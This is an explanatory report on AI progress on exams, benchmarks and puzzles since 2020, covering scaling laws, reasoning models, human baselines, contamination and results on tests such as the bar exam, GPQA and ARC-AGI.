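# How far and how fast AI has reached expert level in exams, strategy work and video games since 2020

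## What "human level" means and what has been scaled since 2020

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people mainly using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with an answer key or a video game with a points total. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, leading AI systems now meet or exceed the human baseline on long-running tests of image recognition, language understanding and academic knowledge. They have reached or come close to it on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics.

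The significance of a "human level" result depends on which people the AI system was compared with and how they took the test. How quickly AI systems reached that level depends largely on scaling, which means increasing the computing power ("compute"), data and model size used to train a system. Scaling later came to include the compute a system uses to answer.

### How a language model learns

Most of the systems behind these results are language models. A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

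The loss measures how poor the predictions are. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability is one half and 2.3 if it is one tenth. Developers average this over many tokens. After this stage, called pre-training, they usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

The text that models are trained to predict includes textbooks, worked solutions and records of games. A model cannot predict the next line of a worked solution well without picking up some of the method, so learning to predict text can also help it pass exams.

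### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, asked how the loss falls as models grow. They trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that a power law fits the results:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the loss on text outside the training set, and N is the number of parameters, not counting those that only encode vocabulary and position. N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, whose value depends on how one splits text into tokens. The exponent α, about 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls as N grows. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Laws of the same form hold for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for compute (0.050), as long as nothing else limits the model. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 11%. But the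 gains continued across more than six orders of magnitude, and a developer could estimate how much a larger training run would lower the loss before paying for it.

With a fixed compute budget, training a larger model means using less text. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, because each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any new compute should go into model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. Developers followed this approach, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

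Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the division. They trained over 400 models and, as one of three methods, fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not completely predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs. This α is not the exponent in the 2020 law.

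For a fixed compute budget, loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. If both exponents are about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Model size and data should therefore each grow roughly with the square root of compute.

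Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. They attribute much of the disagreement with the 2020 result to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the adjustments shrink during training) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

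Both laws describe loss, which is only loosely related to exam scores. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

### Growth in training compute

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase is a factor of about 10,000. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to 900 times as much as Gopher's.

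Developers increased training compute by running more chips in parallel, using better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Because the price per unit of computation also fell, the cost of a training run grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year, more slowly than compute.

Size alone has not determined which model is best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. By then, the large companies were spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training recipes. How much of the progress is due to compute and how much to such recipes is still disputed.

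### Reasoning models and compute at answering time

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The training problems need answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass a set of tests.

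DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known example. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and fixed rules score each one. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. As Stanford HAI explains, this requires neither labeled data nor a second model as a critic. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because training reinforces habits such as checking a step or starting again if they tend to lead to right answers. The method applies most directly to mathematics and programming, where fixed rules can check an answer, and less directly to tasks without an answer key, such as writing a business plan.

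Long working also moves some of the compute from training to use. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a short reply uses around a hundred times the compute of one that writes 100. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the price of OpenAI's top model as $40 per million output tokens, so 10,000 tokens cost 40 cents. A user can use even more compute by having the model try a problem many times and taking the most common answer.

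One model can therefore have several scores on the same test. Each figure in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its first GPT-6 model, is the highest the model reached at any effort setting, whereas people who sit an exam have one time limit.

### Making a human baseline

A good human baseline is expensive, and many benchmark builders do without one. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for participants. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "superhuman" performance. They also offered a checklist for designing and reporting such studies. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities,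 developers should likewise state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and where their test differed from the AI's.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an ideal baseline might use a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Actual studies differ a good deal from this, often for sensible reasons.

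ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that players must work out without instructions. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the organizers tested 486 members of the public, with ten first-time players for each game and a 30-minute limit. They kept a game only if at least two people finished it, so the set excludes games that nearly everyone failed. Participants in *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, received $340 for a nominal four and a half hours. They could use web search and algebra software but no AI, and conditions varied somewhat between sessions.

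*AppSci-Bench* (2026) sets tasks that involve building a software agent for a business user. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and they were allowed an AI coding assistant. The "human" score therefore measures people working with AI, which may be the fairer comparison for an employer but is weak evidence of unaided skill.

How a study summarizes human scores matters as much as whom it tests. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) used 517 online participants, whose results varied widely, often because of effort rather than ability. Its "human" score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts on each problem. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in AI research, hired 24 experienced researchers, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, and used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline. Taking the best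 attempt on each task can produce a baseline higher than any one person's score. If two experts attempt ten tasks and each does better on five, the combined "expert" score is higher than either expert's own.

Published charts often put such different figures under one label. In a chart from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the human figures for two tests are expert scores, while for two others the people and the AI systems worked on different samples of tasks. These differences are in the report's notes, so someone who reads only the chart could easily miss them.

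### Average person, expert or best

"Human level" can mean the level of an average test-taker, a trained expert or the best performer alive, and these may be very far apart. On MMLU, the average rater scored 34.5%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing, while the figure for experts is 89.8%. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in 2022, well above the average rater but well below the expert figure. Expert level here means scoring at least as well as people trained in the tested field, which may be far below the level of the best people in that field.

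Stanford HAI puts different tests on one chart by dividing the best model's score by the human baseline, so that 105% means a score 5% above the baseline. An invented example shows how much hangs on the divisor. Say a model scores 77 on a test where the average person scores 50, the trained expert 70 and the best person 90:

| Human baseline | Calculation | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 77 / 50 | 154% |
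| Trained expert | 77 / 70 | 110% |
| Best person | 77 / 90 | 86% |

All three percentages are correct, but they are hard to compare between tests. On a test with a maximum score of 100, a baseline of 90 caps the result at 111%, while a baseline of 50 allows 200%. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms. This avoids the problem of the cap but requires everyone's scores, not just the mean. Even a system in the 99th percentile of an ordinary sample may also be well below a world champion.

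### Contamination, saturation and the harness

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than skill. The usual defenses are to keep the questions private or to write new ones. OpenAI wrote new ones for a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the existing benchmark and 39.0% on a new version with flaws from the previous three months. The gap is a reason to distrust the 100%, but it is not a measure of contamination, because harder material could account for part of it.

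A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close together near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. In OpenAI's launch table, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, but between 19.1% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. The ceiling can be below 100% because some questions have faulty answer keys. Stanford HAI cites invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks, but its chart labels these as precision (the share that were actually invalid) among 50 flagged items, so the rate across a whole test is probably much lower.

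The harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, gives it tools and carries out its actions. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions and see the results. A harness may turn a game's screen into text, keep notes for the model or let it run code, and each of these can change the score without changing the model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for such a gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, since that is what people use. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness, which changed two settings, and said the changes did not specifically target the test.

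### The leading systems in late 2026

The strongest publicly released systems are general-purpose language models, which are not built for one particular task and can often read images too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work.

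Google's Gemini models are the other main American family. Models whose parameters anyone can download are behind closed models, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in that field.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of overall capability, which combines many benchmarks. The institute also gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the institute's standard for an employee.

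## Exams written for people: admission, school and professional licensing

School, admission and licensing exams already have a human baseline. Many thousands of people sit them under controlled conditions, and exam boards publish pass marks and often the full distribution of scores. A developer can give the same exam to a language model and look up how many people it outscored, without recruiting anyone. But models are rarely tested the way people are, and the published scores do not always come from the right comparison group.

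### GPT-3 and the SAT

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 374 analogy questions of a kind that the SAT, an American college entrance exam, included until 2005. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, gives an example in which the candidate must choose, from five pairs of words, the pair related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness". The answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy".

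GPT-3 got 65.2% right when the prompt (the text a model receives) included several solved examples, which researchers call few-shot prompting. It got 59.1% with one example and 53.7% with none. College applicants averaged 57%, and guessing gives 20%, so GPT-3 beat the average applicant only when the prompt included at least one solved example.

The 57% is an estimate. *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations* derives it from the whole 78-question verbal part of the SAT. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point. The College Board, which runs the SAT, converted this raw score to a scale from 200 to 800. In 2002 college-bound students averaged 504, which corresponds to a raw score of 36 and is higher than about 48% of test-takers scored. Someone who answers all 78 questions and gets 57% right earns about 44.5 points, loses about 8.5 and ends up with 36.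 The estimate assumes that analogies are as hard as the other verbal questions. If they are slightly harder, as they may be, the true human average was a little under 57%.

### GPT-4's exam results

Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave results for 34 exams and tests, from the bar exam to a sommelier theory paper. OpenAI used recent past papers or practice exams it had bought. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained solved examples from a similar exam, each with an explanation. GPT-4 wrote its own explanation and then chose an answer. OpenAI usually tuned this procedure on one exam paper, then ran GPT-4 once on a second paper for the final score.

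The model also got a single attempt at each written answer. OpenAI set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.6 for these answers and 0.3 for the multiple-choice explanations. One or two outside graders with experience of the exam marked the formal essays, and OpenAI marked the other written answers against the official guidelines. The model received images directly in the multiple-choice sections, but in the written sections staff described diagrams in words, which gave it some help that human candidates do not get.

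OpenAI could convert marks into percentiles more precisely for some exams than for others. For the GRE, a graduate school admission test, it multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, so 82.5% on the quantitative part became 163. It then looked up the percentile for 163 in a published table. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for college credit, have only five grades. About 15% of candidates get the top grade, a 5, in biology, so that grade places the model somewhere between the 85th and the 100th percentile.

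| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT Math | 590 of 800 (70th) | 700 of 800 (89th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
| GRE Verbal | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
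| AP Biology | 4 of 5 (62nd–85th) | 5 of 5 (85th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |

GPT-4 improved most on exams with definite answers. It did not improve on GRE Writing or the two AP English exams, which depend heavily on writing. Most of its exam ability came from pre-training. It averaged 73.7% across the multiple-choice sections before OpenAI trained it further on human feedback, and 74.0% afterwards.

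OpenAI also checked for contamination. It removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random 50-character strings and searched the training data for them. If any string turned up, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It concluded that contamination had little effect overall, since removing the questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

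OpenAI's check for exam questions in the training data flagged 39% of the LSAT questions, yet GPT-4 got only 64% of those right, against 84% of the rest. The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* offers a likely explanation, that the flagged questions may have been harder. If so, the comparison cannot show how much the model gained from having seen them. On the AP English Literature multiple-choice section, GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions, with 76% right against 60%, but only ten questions were not flagged. The check also misses reworded versions of exam questions, and OpenAI did not run it on the data from the later training stage.

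### The Uniform Bar Exam

Would-be lawyers in many US states take the Uniform Bar Exam, which lasts twelve hours over two days. It has 200 multiple-choice questions worth 200 points, six essay questions worth 120, and two practical tasks worth 80, in which candidates write a legal document from supplied material. Most of these states set the pass mark between 260 and 270 out of 400.

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part in December 2022 and found it about 17 percentage points behind human candidates. They thought a model might pass that part within 18 months, and one did in about three. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024, first circulated in March 2023) gave GPT-4 the whole exam. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 68.0% for the average student on a practice platform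 and 49.2% for ChatGPT. It was ahead of students in contracts (88% against 70%) but behind them in torts, the law of civil wrongs (65% against 71%). In about 15% of torts questions, it ranked the correct answer last of the four.

GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts, where 4 is usually a pass. It scored 297 points in total: 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. The written scores convert 4.2 out of 6 directly into 70% of the points available. Real exam boards adjust written marks to match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 would not necessarily earn a human candidate the same 140 points for the written parts.

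GPT-4's "90th percentile" on the bar exam had a weaker basis than its score. OpenAI said GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers but cited no source, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the number to a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. Only a chart from a February sitting in Illinois comes close to giving that result. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower, with a median of about 264 in that February sitting compared with 282 in July.

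Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution for these groups. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve with the official first-timer average of 287.6, and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. On that curve about 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. To compare it with those who passed, one removes the bottom 31%. That leaves 69% of candidates, of whom 31 points' worth scored below GPT-4, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract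 gives 48% for the same group, but its results tables give 45%.)

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, so the right comparison depends on the claim being tested. First-time candidates are the fairest group for judging whether GPT-4 did better than most people who try to become lawyers, and it beat most of them. The last row is closer to a comparison with practising lawyers, and there GPT-4 did not beat most of the group. Even that comparison is imperfect, because candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark and may not try to.

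The written marks are the least certain part of the result. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, agreed on them through discussion. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from real candidates, whose marks are unknown. They did not have the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive, and they knew which model had written each answer. They also gave the model lightly edited sub-questions, one at a time. Katz and his co-authors replied to such doubts that they had marked conservatively and that colleagues who saw samples gave equal or higher marks. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half of the exam.

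Changing the prompt alone also affected the results. In Martínez's 50 runs of the multiple-choice part, the model scored 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. Simply asking it to answer the question lowered the score to 70.9%, while including several solved examples raised it to 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

Martínez replicated the multiple-choice half of GPT-4's bar exam result, and OpenAI's report lists the exam with 0% of its questions flagged for contamination. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, was therefore not quite right to object that nobody had replicated the result and that OpenAI's documents did not address contamination. The original researchers reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides accept that GPT-4 passed, since its total was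 28 points above the usual pass mark and only very generous marking could have produced that margin.

### Medicine and finance

Scores on medical exams rose in a similar way. In early 2023 ChatGPT scored near the pass mark, roughly 60%, on questions from the three steps of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine, had reached 67.6% on MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of that exam, and its successor Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% within months. General-purpose models soon caught up with the specialized ones, and by 2025 the best reasoning models scored around 95%. OpenAI reported 53% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for GPT-4 on a different set of 1,080 questions, which practicing doctors use to test their knowledge.

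These are multiple-choice questions about a written case. All the information needed to answer is on the page, so the candidate does not have to examine a patient or decide what to ask.

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels, the third of which requires some written answers. Early language models struggled with it. By late 2025, several reasoning models had passed mock papers at all three levels, including the written part. The mock papers come from preparation material, so they are less useful than a new exam for ruling out that the models saw the questions in training.

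### National entrance exams in 2024–2026

Exam authorities write new entrance papers every year, so a model that finished training before the exam and has no web access cannot have seen the questions.

Chatbots' results were still modest on the 2024 gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. The Shanghai AI Lab gave seven chatbots papers in three subjects, and the human examiners who marked the answers were not told that machines had written them. Yicai Global's *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China's College Entrance Math Test* reports that Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first with 303 points out of 420, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o with 296. All seven failed mathematics, where the best score was 75 out of 150.

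ChatGPT's scores on Japan's Common Test for university admission have risen quickly. About 500,000 people take the test each January, and the AI company LifePrompt has given it to ChatGPT every year since 2024. On the subjects that applicants to one University of Tokyo humanities program usually take, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams*. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* also gives an overall score of 97% across all 15 subjects in 2026, with full marks in nine, including mathematics and chemistry, and the lowest score, 90%, in Japanese.

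The University of Tokyo then sets its own, much harder exam with written answers. ChatGPT failed it in 2024. In 2026 LifePrompt gave the models scanned images of the papers, so nobody had to describe the diagrams, according to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026). Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large preparatory school, marked the written answers. For the most competitive track, which leads to medicine, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496, while the best human candidate scored 453, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. These scores combine the Common Test with the university's own exam, as Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports.

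This result compares the model with that year's top human scorer, a far higher standard than the average applicant in the 2020 SAT result. GPT-5.2 got full marks in mathematics on a paper that many considered difficult. The university marked the human scripts and Kawaijuku marked the model's, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the difference in markers is unlikely to explain all 50 points.

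Long written answers remained a weakness. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports that ChatGPT scored only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history, but still placed first at Kyoto University. A candidate who earns nearly full marks elsewhere can come first overall despite a low essay score.

Essay marks also vary more with the marker. A Chinese newspaper gave six models the essay topic from Shanghai's 2026 gaokao, with one prompt and one attempt each. A former schoolteacher marked the essays on five criteria, including knowledge, style, and whether the text avoided empty phrases and sounded human. DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for first with 66 marks, and GPT-5.5 came last with 53, a grade of C (unwire.hk, 2026). The newspaper judged the essays clearly better than the previous year's. With only one essay per model and one marker,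 the order could easily change with another topic or teacher.

### Does a high score mean the same thing for a model?

An exam covers only a small part of what a profession requires. It works for people because those who can answer its questions usually have related abilities that it does not test. A candidate who knows the law of evidence in detail has probably also learned to read a case file and notice what is missing from it. That connection comes from how people learn, so it may not hold for a system trained to predict text.

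GPT-4's results give some reason for doubt. It scored in the 99th percentile on GRE Verbal but no higher than the 22nd on AP English Literature. It ranked in the top 1% in a semifinal of the US biology olympiad, yet on a school mathematics contest with five options per question it answered 20% correctly, the score expected from guessing. Some people have uneven abilities too, but few would do this well in the biology semifinal and no better than chance in the mathematics contest.

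Martínez makes three objections to the bar exam. People take it without books, while a model has absorbed much of the legal literature in training and in effect takes it "open-book". The exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to a lawyer's work. The first objection is the weakest, because a lawyer who uses the model benefits from that knowledge however the model acquired it. The other two also apply to human candidates, but they, unlike models, take the exam after years of law school.

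New exams address part of this criticism. The questions in Japan's 2026 exams did not exist when the companies trained the models, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Full marks on a new mathematics exam that requires written solutions are strong evidence of skill in that kind of mathematics. But new exams resemble old ones, and practice on past exams helps models as it helps students. An employer also cannot tell from the scores whether a model would do well at tasks the exam leaves out.

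One part of the bar exam, the practical tasks, resembles legal work. Candidates must apply the law in the supplied file even where it differs from real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to bring in outside rules from its training data, and were surprised that it mostly did not. Its average score on these tasks was as high as on the ordinary essays. It still made serious mistakes in the essays, such as miscalculating how to divide the assets of an invalid trust, and the researchers advised lawyers to have a person check its output.

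There is little direct evidence that exam scores predict professional performance. In law, the limited evidence suggests a gap between the two. The written half of the bar exam is closer to practice than the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 beat only about 15% of the candidates who passed on the written half, against 69% on multiple choice. Martínez also cites research in which GPT-4 scored below average on law school exams. Newer models write much better than GPT-4 did, so these figures don't indicate their legal ability. However, when Epoch AI tried six of these newer models on its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

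## Question sets written to be hard for AI

Exams written for people no longer distinguish between the best AI models once those models all pass. Since 2020 researchers have therefore built question sets meant to stay difficult for longer. In the most thorough version of this method, experts write questions in their own field, and the organizers keep only those that current models get wrong. Other experts check the remaining questions. The organizers then publish part of the set and keep the rest private, so that they can later see whether a model does suspiciously better on the public part. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely private.

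### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU, the test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, used none of these filters and relied on covering many subjects. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students gathered 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The researchers gave GPT-3 up to five solved examples before each question and took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability.

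GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Its smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The full model scored 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. It could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, not the result of a group of experts sitting the test. Where figures existed, they used the 95th-percentile score of real candidates, which is about 87% for the medical licensing questions. Otherwise, they made what they call an educated guess. Matching the expert score therefore means performing roughly as well as a top-5% candidate in every subject, which no single person could do.

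Gopher reached 60% in December 2021, a level that forecasters had expected between June 2022 and June 2023, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Google reported the first score above the expert estimate in December 2023, when its Gemini Ultra model got 90.0% by sampling 32 worked answers per question and looking for a consensus. The model got 83.7% with the standard five-example prompt, so when AI passed the expert estimate depends on which procedure one accepts. By January 2025, scores above 90% were common.

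MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has over 12,000 questions with ten options instead of MMLU's four, so guessing helps less. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Actual scores fell by more than that, typically 16% to 33%, so the new questions are probably harder as well. Stanford HAI reports that two OpenAI models one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026 the best models were close together on MMLU-Pro too, with the top 15 all scoring between 87.0% and 91.2%.

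### GPQA and "Google-proof" questions

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", appeared in late 2023. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions, and others from the same field checked them by answering them. The questions are "Google-proof" in the sense that skilled people from other fields usually got them wrong, even though they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour on each question on average. These outsiders scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

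*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts scored 65% on the questions, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognized. The best model at the time scored 39%. The experts' score was low partly because expertise is narrow. A chemist who works on polymers, for example, may struggle with a question on organic synthesis. Some of the questions they missed may also have been faulty.

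Most published results now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. These are generally questions that the checking experts got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. This selection raises the expert score, which Stanford HAI gives as 81.2%. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to exceed it, with 87.7% in late 2024, about a year after GPQA's release. The fair comparison for o3 is with this 81.2%, not the experts' 65% on the full set, so its lead over the experts is about 13 questions.

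The best score reached 93% in 2025 and 96.0% in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra. A model that scores 96.0% misses about eight questions, and the leading models' scores are so close that a few flawed questions could decide the ranking.

### Humanity's Last Exam

High scores on MMLU led to a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects, organized by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Contributors submitted questions through a system that first tested them on leading models. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly, and these went on to expert reviewers. The organizers kept a further set of questions private.

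When the test launched in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores had to be low because the organizers had already removed questions that these and other models could answer. Launch scores on a test built this way are a poor measure of how far models are from experts.

The models were also badly overconfident. Margondai and colleagues note that the models' stated confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. A model with such a gap might state 80% confidence and be right less than 10% of the time.

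According to Stanford HAI, the best accuracy rose by 30 points in a year, from under 10% to 38.3% in 2025. Part of such a rise can come from newer models differing from those used to filter the questions, but that difference cannot plausibly account for 30 points. There is no comparable human score. Each question's author could presumably answer it, but nobody has the expertise to do well across the whole set.

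### ARC-AGI: puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI tests, by contrast, are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, or to continue a line until it meets an object. Academic knowledge does not help. People need about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

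AI systems stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. The leading entry in that year's public competition, which limits computing power, reached 55.5%. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more compute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the benchmark that successful systems exploited. For instance, most tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program can often find the right rule by trying enough candidates.

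ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one task. Its makers tested the tasks on over 400 untrained people, mostly in person in San Diego, and kept those that people had solved. Essentially every task was solved by at least one person, but Margondai and colleagues report that only 62% of the 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. Leading AI systems scored under 5% at release.

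Compute limits again held back the competition entries, and the best scored 24.0% in 2025. Progress was much faster without those limits. On the February 2026 leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduces, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

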